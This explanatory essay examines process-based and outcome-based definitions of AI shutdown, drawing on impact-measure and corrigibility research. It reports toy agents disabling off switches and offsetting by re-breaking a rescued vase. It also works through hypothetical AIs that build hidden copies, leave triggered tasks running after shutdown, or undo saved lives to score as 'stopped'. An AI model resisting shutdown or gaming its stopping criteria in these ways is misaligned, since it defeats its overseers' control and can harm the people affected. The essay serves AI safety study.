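# Offsetting and Cleanup When AI Shutdown Is Defined by Outcomes

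## Two ways to say that an AI system has stopped

In AI safety research, shutdown means stopping an AI system that is already running, and it can be defined in two ways. Under a process-based definition, the system has stopped when its computation and actions have ended and no copies of it are running. Under an outcome-based definition, it has stopped when the world is close enough to a specified world that lacks its influence. If that specified world is one in which the system never ran, a system that has already acted must undo both the good and the bad it did to count as stopped, and it may have a reason to remove the evidence that it existed.

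The two definitions can disagree even in an ordinary case. Suppose a household hires a gardener, who mows the lawn, starts a sprinkler in the flower beds and takes on two labourers to dig a pond. When the owner later tells him to stop, he puts down his tools and sits down. He has stopped in the process-based sense. But the sprinkler is still running and the labourers, whom nobody has told to stop, are still digging, so anyone judging by the garden would say that his work is continuing.

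### What a halted program leaves behind

The effects of an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, accounts and sometimes machinery) can continue after the agent stops. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, Perez (2026) lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply. Interrupting it at any of these places does not affect the messages, payments and database entries it has already produced elsewhere. Perez writes, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." In one of the study's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and knocks out the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not bring the plants back, and their capacity takes days to return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction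 between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

The sprinkler and the labourers are examples of pending actions, while the mown lawn is a completed change. People seem to want an outcome-based definition mostly because of pending actions. Much of the trouble with such definitions arises because a comparison of worlds includes both pending actions and completed changes.

One large advantage of the process-based definition is that someone can check whether it has been met. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as the end of operation of a model, its training and all the derivatives that its developer controlled, and an inspector could verify that. But as Perez points out, the definition did not cover the places where a deployed system acts. Supporters of a process-based definition can extend it somewhat by counting copies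 and subordinate AI agents as parts of the system. The labourers are harder to include because they are not copies of the gardener and are doing ordinary work for what they take to be an ordinary employer.

A chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control while it runs, so halting it abruptly can set off a runaway reaction. A proper shutdown ends in a safe state that the designers have defined in advance. The European Union's AI Act borrows this idea when it requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but it doesn't specify what a safe state is. Engineers can define one for a reactor, but nobody can list in advance everything it would involve for an AI system that may have moved money, sent instructions and hired people in ways its makers did not foresee. The appeal of comparing the world with one that lacks the system's influence is that the comparison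 includes every change the system made, even those nobody anticipated.

### Baseline, deviation measure, tolerance

An outcome-based definition has three parts. The baseline is the actual or hypothetical state of the world with which one compares the present world. The deviation measure, written *d*, is a number saying how far the present world is from the baseline. The tolerance is the largest deviation at which the system still counts as stopped. If the shutdown signal, the moment at which someone tells the system to stop, comes at time *T*, the system passes when

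*d*(world at *t*, baseline at *t*) ≤ tolerance, for every time *t* from *T* onward,

perhaps with a short allowance for winding down.

Almost everything turns on the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on AI systems that change little in the world, set three candidates side by side. Applied to shutdown, they come out as follows:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when someone switched the system on.
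- The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted.
- The future inaction baseline is the world as it would go on if the system did nothing from the shutdown signal onward.

The lawn example shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose the grass is 6 cm high on Monday and grows 1 cm a day. The gardener cuts it to 3 cm on Wednesday and does nothing from Friday on.

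| Height of the grass (cm) | Monday: gardener starts | Wednesday: he mows | Friday: owner says stop | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lawn | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Starting-state baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Initial inaction baseline | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Future inaction baseline | – | – | 5 | 7 |

Let *d* be the difference in height, and let the tolerance be 2 cm. The gardener passes against the starting-state baseline on Friday and Sunday. By the following Tuesday the grass has reached 9 cm and he fails, although he has touched nothing. To keep counting as stopped, he would have to keep mowing. Naiff and Goel call this the interference problem, since a system held to such a baseline has an incentive to counteract changes made by other people and nature. They set the starting-state baseline aside for this reason.

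Measured against the initial inaction baseline, he is 5 cm off on both Friday and Sunday, so he fails on both days. The sprinkler and the pond also count against him, as the owner wanted, but so does the neat lawn, which the owner presumably liked.

The deviation from the future inaction baseline is zero for as long as he stays on the wall, because the actual garden and the baseline garden are identical. He turned the sprinkler on before the signal, so it runs in the baseline too, and the beds can flood without changing *d*. A system that simply halts will always pass, and in that respect this baseline gives the same answer as the process-based definition. The baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means at the moment of the signal. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a bend, where doing nothing causes a crash.

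The deviation measure is easy to define for grass but very hard to define for the world. If it compares the world atom by atom, any activity makes an enormous difference, so a tolerance of zero would rule out every system that had ever run. Cruder measures can give too little weight to changes that matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an older example in which an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side and that over a billion years this will shift the orbits of the planets. If *d* counts displaced mass, the death of every human being is tiny compared with that shift. A usable measure has to take into account which changes matter to people, and specifying those changes brings back part of the work that the baseline was supposed to save.

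One can record the starting-state baseline exactly, for example by photographing a lawn on Monday. But the initial inaction baseline is a world that did not happen, so someone, most likely the system itself, has to estimate it. Naiff and Goel therefore list a predictive model of the world as a requirement, alongside the baseline and the measure.

### The world with the system and the world without it

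The comparison with a world that lacks the system is familiar from research on "low impact", where the aim is an AI that people could trust with a crude goal because it changes little else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave it a mathematical form. Let X be the event that the AI comes on, and not-X the event that it stays off. For both events to have some probability, they imagine the switch-on signal passing along a wire and through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is then almost certain, but not quite, and one can ask what the world is likely to be given X and what it is likely to be given not-X. The AI's utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is

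U = u − μR.

The AI maximizes *u* − μ*R*, where *u* scores the ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, *R* is a penalty for the difference between the world given X and the world given not-X, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. *u* has an upper bound and *R* has none, so a huge success cannot make up for a huge impact. Suppose *u* runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 10. A plan that achieves the goal completely with *R* = 0.3 scores 1 − 3 = −2. The AI prefers a plan that gets nine-tenths of the way with *R* = 0.02, which scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

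They offer several candidates for *R*. One begins with millions or billions of unrelated variables: the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every variable fall into one group, and *R* is the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any group. In symbols, with V_w for the list of values in world *w*,

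R = max over *w* of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|.

The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing at least some of so many variables. Another candidate takes a wide range of utility functions and checks that learning whether the AI was turned on makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Both use probabilities because Armstrong and Levinstein do not want large but unpredictable effects to count as high impact. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election, and this changes the result. Nobody could have predicted that, and any number of other small things could have had the same effect.

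The penalty applies to an AI at work, not to shutdown. But replacing *d* with *R* and the baseline with the not-X world gives an outcome-based definition of shutdown, in which the system has stopped once the world given X is within tolerance of the world given not-X. The not-X world is almost the same as the initial inaction baseline. In the gardener example, the not-X world is one where nobody ever hired the gardener, and the initial inaction baseline is one where he arrived on Monday and did nothing all week. Naiff and Goel treat the two as versions of one idea, and the lawn is the same in both. The difference may matter to the household, though, because in the second case it has a stranger on the property all week and has to pay him.

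In the not-X world, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, people who had built an AI and found that the signal had not got through would probably try again. That world would then soon contain the system too, unless the designers made the AI exclude such second attempts from its calculations.

### Defining the stop, and getting the system to accept it

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shutdown button to this literature and asked how to build systems that cooperate when their creators step in to correct them. This is difficult because staying on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to interfere with its off switch. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) split the task into two parts. The first is to find a utility function that really means "suspend yourself safely to disk". The second is to build an agent that switches to that utility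 function when someone presses the button, and that has no incentive to press the button or to keep people from pressing it.

The two kinds of definition are rival answers to the first part. Yudkowsky saw that this part was not trivial, because a system whose only goal was to be off might build a hidden copy of itself to pursue its earlier goal, or take over all the matter in the universe to make sure it stayed off. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, a companion entry on the same site, gives the modest target as "just switch yourself off and do nothing else". It describes a better but harder version that would also cancel the system's earlier plans with little effect on the world, and recommends leaving that version for later.

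Recent papers concentrate on the second part and tend to cover the first with only a phrase or a variable. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, sets the task of designing agents that shut down when a button is pressed, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. In the model, the agent "shuts down immediately" after the press, and the decision tree ends there. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a variable that is 1 for shutdown and 0 otherwise. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the wordings of Soares and Thornley and replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, but leaves "shut down" itself undefined. This brief treatment is reasonable in work about whether agents tamper with buttons, but it means that Thornley's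 theorems describe a shutdown after which the agent has nothing left to do. An agent that had to make repairs in the world before it counted as stopped would still have choices to make after the press, so the decision tree would have to continue.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) define shutdown more explicitly in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, because they propose AIs whose only final goal is to shut down, and that goal needs a definition. They define it as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. They count it as a merit that this is much easier to state than human flourishing. It is easier, because the definition leaves out the rest of the world. Even so, they have difficulty with what "the system" covers, since an AI that regarded every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure it was gone.

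The newest tests of real models are entirely process-based. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session and counts a reply of TERMINATE as a stop. On two of its three sets of tasks, the model's commands are never executed, so there are no continuing effects to check for.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a shutdown variable that covers the system "and any subagents", so a chatbot that obeys in one window and opens another does not count as shut down. Past effects matter through a separate requirement that the agent be "cautious", meaning that if it shuts down, the expected utility for the human is not below a neutral level. This requirement is meant to stop an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare turn it off. A gardener whose sprinkler was about to ruin the house could fail it. The lawn he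 had already mown would not count against him, because the requirement concerns how the owner fares, not how the garden differs from what it would have been without him.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, comes closest to an outcome-based definition. Conitzer also gives the AI a primary goal of shutting down, and wants it to do so "gracefully and quickly, without influencing the world much". Otherwise the AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first release other AIs to make sure that it is shut down. The paper refers to research on minimising changes to the environment for a more exact meaning. But its examples are all things that a system might do while shutting down, and it does not discuss a system that has run for a year and changed a great deal before the shutdown signal comes. For that system, "without influencing the world much" could mean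 leaving everything as it is, if influence is measured from the signal, or putting everything back, if it is measured from the day the system was switched on.

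## How matching the world without the AI becomes a duty to undo

People switch an AI system on so that it will make a difference. If they define its shutdown by the initial inaction baseline, the world as it would have been had the system never acted, then every difference it has made counts against it when the shutdown signal arrives. The deviation at that moment is the residue. The residue alone creates a duty to undo, whether the system is friendly or hostile.

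### From residue to duty

Let *w* be the state of the world at the signal and *b* the state it would be in if the system had never acted, so that the residue is *d*(*w*, *b*). Now the system goes idle. The actual world runs forward from *w*, the baseline world runs forward from *b*, and the system does nothing in either. A prediction of what follows from a given state if the system does nothing is an inaction rollout. If Iᵏ(*w*) stands for the state that the rollout from *w* reaches after *k* days, the deviation on day *k* is

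*d*(Iᵏ(*w*), Iᵏ(*b*)).

Physics and other people work the same way in both rollouts, so the deviation's future depends on how they affect a difference that already exists. In the simplest model, each day multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor *g*, so a deviation of *r* at the signal becomes *r*·*g*ᵏ after *k* days. If *g* is below 1, the deviation fades. If *g* is exactly 1, it persists, and if *g* is above 1, it eventually grows past any tolerance, however small *r* is.

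An idle system whose effects start outside the tolerance counts as stopped only once those effects fade to within it. If they persist above the tolerance or grow, the system can meet the definition only by acting again to push the world toward the baseline. Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion about agents that have already done something impactful, and add that the baseline doesn't account for any harm the reversal may cause.

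An idle system can avoid the duty to clean up only if someone else does the cleanup. The rollouts include other people's reactions, so a leak that a plumber will find tomorrow is a fading effect, while the same leak behind a locked door may be a growing one.

Stopping a machine can take effort, but in the ordinary sense of the word, that effort ends once the machine is at rest. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can halt with a red button, with a process plant, where operators have to go through a sequence of steps. A driver has to brake, but has stopped driving once the car is parked, even if the passengers are now in a different town. The initial inaction baseline fits poorly with this ordinary meaning because it would not count the driver as stopped until the passengers were back where they would have been without the trip.

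The mismatch also appears in formal models. Carey and Everitt represent the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown event as separate variables, with the decision leading to the event. Under an outcome-based definition, the event would also depend on everything the agent had done before the signal, so an agent could decide to obey and go idle at once, yet still not count as having shut down.

### Thirty days in the clinics

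Suppose an AI runs a town's clinics for 30 days. The town then tells it to stop, and the previous managers take over again. An inspector compares three quantities with the initial inaction baseline, each of them separately and each with a tolerance of 1:

- The AI ran the sterilising equipment hard, and the main building is 8 units warmer than it would have been. This heat disturbance halves every day.
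- Forty patients are alive who would have died. That figure stays at 40.
- The AI left a valve open. The leak starts at 0.5 units and doubles every day.

If the AI does nothing after the signal, the deviations run as follows.

| Days after the signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patients | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Leak | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Within tolerance | leak | leak | none | heat | heat |

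The heat reaches tolerance on day 3, since 8 must halve three times to reach 1. A three-day allowance for winding down would excuse it entirely. The leak is within tolerance at the signal, exactly at the limit on day 1 and over it on day 2. An inspector who checked only at the moment of the signal would fail the AI for heat that will fade without intervention, and would miss the growing leak. The definition therefore has to cover every time from the signal onward. Even if the patients are left out, the heat and the leak are never both within tolerance on the same day.

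To count as stopped, the AI must both close the valve and bring the figure of 40 down to 1. The comparison doesn't show which of these two changes people would want. Whether taking away a benefit is a harm is a moral question, and the answer doesn't affect the numbers.

Whether an effect fades, persists or grows depends partly on what is measured and over what period. The heat fades because the inspector measures temperature. If the inspector measured the position of every molecule, the two worlds would never match again. Armstrong and Levinstein count an action as low impact when any difference it makes gets lost in entropy or in some chaotic and unpredictable process, so on their view the heat is about as low impact as an effect can be. Over a few weeks, the difference between the worlds stays at about forty patients. Over a century, those forty will die of other causes, but they may have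 had children and grandchildren who do not exist in the baseline world, so an effect that persists on one timescale can grow on another.

Chaos poses a harder problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that many real environments are so sensitive to small disturbances that the state after any ordinary action differs fundamentally from the state after inaction. If *d* compares one particular history with another, changes in the town's weather count as a growing effect of running the clinics, and no cleanup will remove them. They favour comparing probabilities instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, so that disturbances from all other sources average out. This works for the clinics too, because nobody could have forecast which day it would rain, so running them hardly changes the probability of rain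 on any given day.

But the remedy weakens as systems improve. Armstrong and Levinstein note that when an AI has difficulty predicting an outcome, the two probabilities are closer together. A system that forecasts better will foresee more of its own effects, so its residue will be larger.

Growing effects can arise in everyday settings, although the best-known example is exotic. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Pressing its shutdown button suspends the AI, but the nanomachines already made may carry on. Lu (2026) gives a more everyday case in *Safe AI Evaluation*. An agent sets up a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The program may do almost nothing until the agent is shut down, which triggers the task. Lu proposes disabling the task before stopping the agent.

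### Starting the comparison at the signal

If the inspector uses the future inaction baseline instead, the baseline world after *k* days is Iᵏ(*w*). The actual world is also Iᵏ(*w*) if the AI stays idle, so the two worlds never differ in the heat, the patients or the leak. The AI therefore has nothing to undo, and the forty patients are safe from it.

Like the gardener's sprinkler, the leak makes no difference to the result, even on day 10, when it has reached 512 units.

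Suppose the AI closes the valve just after the signal. On day 2 the leak is 0 in the actual world and 2 in the baseline world. This difference exceeds the tolerance, so the repair makes the AI count as still running. A nurse could close the valve without this consequence if she would have done so anyway, because then she closes it in both worlds.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a close parallel using the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action. An agent driving on a straight road accelerates toward a red light and a pedestrian, then keeps a constant speed unless it does something. An inaction rollout at the moment of accelerating predicts the collision, so the agent is penalized for it immediately, whether or not it later brakes. The collision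 is then the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, while stopping would probably add one.

Designers who penalize an agent throughout its work, as with the driving agent, can penalize it once for the leak, when it opens the valve. A definition of shutdown that applies only from the signal onward can't do this if the AI opened the valve earlier, on day 20 of 30. Partly because of such delayed effects, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommend running the baseline from the beginning, which restores the agent's reason to undo them. They also stress that a baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe or good course of action. An AI could therefore match the baseline exactly and still leave a clinic flooded.

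### Undoing what other people did

With the starting-state baseline, the AI happens not to need to reverse the forty patients' survival, because they were alive when it started. But other things changed in the town during the month. Some patients died whom nobody could have saved, 25 babies were born, and the council's builders finished a new wing. These are all deviations from the starting state, so the AI would have to reverse changes it did not cause. The initial inaction baseline avoids this problem because the same changes would have happened without the AI.

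The list also gets longer every day. The AI could in principle finish its work under the initial inaction baseline, at least where its effects are reversible, but if the baseline were the starting state, it would have to keep undoing changes in the town indefinitely, as the gardener had to keep mowing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, produced this behaviour in a small simulated restaurant. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry human, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. They trained agents with three kinds of penalty for deviating from a baseline. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, since a human eating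 it is an irreversible change. None of the penalties had this effect with baselines built on inaction.

The third penalty avoided the problem only because it had no influence on the agent's behavior. It measured how hard it was to get back to the starting state, which was impossible in this restaurant whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

### When nothing can put it back

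The same thing can happen at shutdown. Suppose the AI also made a scheduling error, and three people died who would have lived. The deviation of 3 exceeds the tolerance of 1, and no later action can change either number, so the AI can never count as stopped, whether it sits idle or keeps working. In Lu's less tragic examples, an agent has changed another organisation's system or sent information outside the test environment, and shutdown cannot necessarily undo it.

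How an AI would act in this position depends on how the designers score failure. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write the third penalty as 1 − R, where R measures how readily the agent can reach the baseline state. After any irreversible action, R is 0 and the penalty is 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. They tested this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box to the side, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route that jams it permanently in a corner. Either push makes the original state unreachable, so both receive the same penalty, and the agent jammed the box in the corner whichever baseline they used.

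Under a pass-or-fail definition of shutdown, an AI that can no longer pass has no reason to avoid further harm, such as another death. Arbital warns that if all outcomes have equal utility, the AI's internal systems carry on under their own inertia, and the resulting behaviour may well be coherent and harmful. A graded measure does better. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized the average loss of reachable states, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable. At shutdown, though, a graded measure would give the AI a reason to keep reducing the deviation wherever it could, even if it never reached the tolerance.

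The AI could instead offset its effect with a different one. The inspector in the clinics counted the particular people who are alive and would otherwise have died. Suppose the inspector had recorded only the number of deaths in the town. With forty people saved and three lost, there are 37 fewer deaths than in the baseline world. Any 36 further deaths would bring the town within tolerance, and they need not be among the forty. The wiki entry *low impact* describes a larger case, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they were.

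Some substitutes are acceptable. Someone whose window the AI has broken will usually be happy with a new one. But the measure has to distinguish a fair replacement from a bad one, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that it may easily fail to. They considered empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment, and noted that it could stay the same if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase.

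Adding variables makes substitution harder, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of them. They concede in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted, and they hope to catch it before it makes sweeping changes. Finer measurement also makes it harder to match the world without the AI at shutdown. If the inspector records names instead of totals, one person can't substitute for another, and more of the AI's actions leave differences it can't remove.

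### A test for inspectors or a goal for the system

The definition sets the conditions for the AI to count as stopped, but it doesn't follow that the AI will try to meet them. If people use the definition only as a test, an idle AI that fails is recorded as "not stopped" and remains idle. The inspector reads the three figures, sends someone to close the valve, and welcomes the outcome for the patients.

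Lu describes arrangements that would keep a test separate in this way. An independent verifier checks whether a shutdown is complete, using criteria and records that the agents cannot change. A monitor collects observations through a one-way channel without altering the agent's inputs or rewards. The verifier's checks are process-based, covering running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, but people could add temperatures and leaks. Similarly, *low impact* suggests using an impact measure to alert operators to a plan's largest effects, and Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high value as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

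Now suppose we train the AI to satisfy the definition. After the signal, it earns one point per day for each quantity within tolerance, for ten days starting with day 0.

| What the AI does at the signal | Heat | Patients | Leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Closes the valve | 7 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Closes the valve and brings the figure of 40 down to 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 27 |

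Closing the valve is worth 8 points and dealing with the patients is worth 10. If the AI earned points only on days when all three quantities passed, closing the valve alone would earn it nothing. The scoring alone gives the AI a motive to deal with the patients, even if it has no ill will toward them.

Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, offer a way to make the point precisely. To find out whether an added reward gives an agent a reason to interfere, they remove the reward for the task and keep only the added one. There is an interference incentive if some policy π then has a higher value from the initial state *s*₀ than the baseline policy π′, which might be doing nothing:

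W_π(*s*₀) > W_π′(*s*₀).

They prove that their own added reward, with the baseline run from the beginning, never creates such an incentive in a deterministic environment. The guarantee holds at *s*₀, where the actual world and the baseline world are still identical. In the clinics, too, an AI that had never acted would score 30 out of 30 by staying idle. A shutdown signal also removes the task, but only after 30 days of action. By then the two worlds differ, and doing nothing is no longer the best policy.

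A test can turn into an objective without anyone intending it. Developers might feed the inspector's verdicts back into training, or keep the versions of a system that pass and discard the rest. For the shutdown-seeking AIs that Goldstein and Robinson propose, whose only final goal is to be shut down, the definition of shutdown is always both test and objective, because the system will try to bring about whatever its designers define as shutdown.

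## The offsetting problem in research on AI side effects

Researchers trying to prevent side effects have seen agents undo their own good work in small simulations unrelated to shutdown. A side effect, as Victoria Krakovna explained in 2021 on the AI safety podcast AXRP, is a change to the environment that the agent didn't need to make to do its task. For example, a robot told to cross a room might break a vase it could have walked around. The designer could forbid breaking the vase, but the room contains many other breakable things, and nobody will list them all.

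The usual remedy is a general penalty for changing things. At every time step the agent receives

*r* − β·*d*,

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the deviation of the present state from a baseline, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. The formula resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's *u* − μ*R*, except that the agent now pays step by step for as long as the deviation lasts. The weight is supposed to separate the changes a task requires from the ones it doesn't. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette should be large enough to cover the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a few steps, so the penalty should outweigh the gain.

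### A vase on a conveyor belt

In the 2018 paper that also contains the sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties on another small grid. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving. The episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to rescue the vase and then stay put.

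With the initial inaction baseline, the agent rescues the vase, collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Keeping the vase intact earns no further reward, so the agent puts it back to avoid further penalties. Krakovna and colleagues named this behaviour offsetting.

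Even a small penalty can make offsetting the higher-scoring choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent loses one point for each step the vase is intact, starting at step 5, when the vase breaks in the baseline world. If the agent leaves the rescued vase alone, it loses points for steps 5 to 20 and finishes with 50 − 16 = 34. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8, it loses points for only three steps and finishes with 47. Doing nothing earns 0. With a penalty of a hundredth of a point per step, the totals are 49.84 and 49.97, so offsetting still scores higher.

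Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version of this environment, the agent found an even better trick, which was to keep moving the vase on and off the belt. She stopped this in what she called a hacky way, by making sure that once the agent puts the vase back, the vase is ahead of it on the belt and can never be caught.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects them by trial and error. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then acted on what they had learned for another 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They measured performance with a separate score that the agent never receives, on which 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is the behaviour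 they want to avoid.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, because it had no reason to touch the vase again. Agents with the initial inaction baseline and a discounted reachability penalty scored 0, even with the best β, so the safety measure itself had caused the problem.

### Why some measures escaped

All of the penalties compare what the agent could still bring about from each world, rather than comparing the two vases directly. The reachability of a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor, which the researchers set to 0.99. If the agent would need four steps to break the vase and return to the baseline state, reachability is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. Unreachability is one minus this figure, so a penalty on it gives a deviation of about 0.04. With β at 30, the agent loses a little over one point for each step the vase stays intact.

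The other two measures are broader. Relative reachability averages how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would be from the baseline. Attainable utility uses a set of arbitrary reward functions instead of states, and measures how much the agent's ability to earn each reward has changed. Both measures can be decrease-only, counting only losses, or absolute, counting both losses and gains.

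The table shows how agents with the initial inaction baseline behaved in the vase environment and in a second test involving an off switch.

| Deviation measure | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | puts it back | leaves it alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | keeps it safe | leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decrease-only | puts it back | disables it |
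| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | puts it back | leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decrease-only | keeps it safe | disables it |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | puts it back | leaves it alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted, decrease-only | mixed | disables it |
| Attainable utility, discounted, absolute | puts it back | leaves it alone |

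Without discounting (γ = 1), only whether the agent can reach a state at all matters. An agent with an intact vase can still break it, so it can reach every state it could reach in the baseline world. It can also reach all the states in which the vase is whole, but a decrease-only measure ignores gains, so the deviation is zero and there is nothing to offset. Undiscounted unreachability gives zero for the same reason. The absolute version of relative reachability counts the gain as a deviation, so the agent breaks the vase to remove that deviation.

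With discounting, even a decrease-only measure shows a small loss, because the broken-vase states are now a few steps further away. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to learning that had probably not converged.

An undiscounted, decrease-only measure avoids the offsetting problem, but it doesn't penalize any change that the agent could reverse, however inconvenient the change is for everyone else. Whether it avoids the problem also depends on the kind of good the agent did. Rescuing a vase closes off no options, because the vase can still break later. Baking a cake uses up the flour permanently, and the measure would keep penalizing the agent for that.

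### The off switch

In the second test, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch first. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under every decrease-only version of relative reachability and attainable utility. In that baseline, the agent does nothing and is switched off, after which it can reach no states and earn no rewards. Staying on therefore counts as a gain in options, which decrease-only measures don't penalize. The absolute versions penalized the gain, and the agent left the switch alone.

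So the leniency that saved the vase also let the agent resist being switched off without penalty. Among the measures in the table, only undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, but under that penalty the agent jammed the box in the corner. So with the initial inaction baseline, no measure they tried passed all four of the sushi, vase, box and off-switch tests.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing

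*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. When the agent rescues the vase, it incurs a penalty for the difference between rescuing it and doing nothing. At the next step, the baseline also has the vase off the belt, so leaving it there incurs no penalty. Putting it back would incur a new penalty, provided that the measure looks far enough ahead to include the breakage.

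The agent therefore incurs a penalty for each change once, when it makes the change and collects any reward for it. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline did well on the vase task. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline also did well, since the vase was intact at the start, but that baseline had already caused problems in the sushi restaurant.

Turner and colleagues also ran an offsetting test of their own, adapted from the same belt. The agent earned 1 point for moving down twice and so saving a vase that would otherwise vanish at the eastern wall. If it then put the vase back, the researchers subtracted 2 points from a score the agent couldn't see. Their penalty was an attainable-utility measure with an absolute difference:

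penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on the *i*-th auxiliary reward function after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. They generated 30 auxiliary reward functions at random and divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to earn those rewards, so its size wouldn't depend on arbitrary units.

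Turner and colleagues compared seven agents on five tests. In the offsetting test, two agents put the vase back: the one that used relative reachability and the one that used their own penalty with the initial inaction baseline. The other five kept it safe, including an ordinary agent with no penalty. Only the complete design, with the stepwise baseline, the absolute difference and planning several steps ahead, passed all five tests.

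Their off-switch results mostly agree with the table above. When they made the measure decrease-only, the agent disabled the switch even with the stepwise baseline. That suggests the agent disabled the switch because the measure ignored gains, whichever inaction baseline the designer picked. The two groups' results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using it left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty weight may explain this difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned their weight, β, as high as 300, whereas Turner and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.67 and report that the agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1.

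### What later designs kept

These early agents were tables of numbers on toy grids, so they are poor evidence about how a current AI system would behave. They do show which behaviour earns the most under a given scoring rule, and a more capable agent with the same rule would have the same reason to offset. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the attainable-utility penalty to larger worlds, which Turner (2022) describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* as based on Conway's Game of Life. In those worlds, a single random auxiliary reward function was enough to avoid many side effects.

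In 2018, the stepwise baseline seemed clearly better to Krakovna, but by 2020 she and her colleagues were recommending the initial inaction baseline because some offsetting is desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop should close it again. On the AXRP podcast, she said she was also less excited about the vase test, because its reward function rewarded the agent for rescuing the vase but did not account for what happened to it afterwards.

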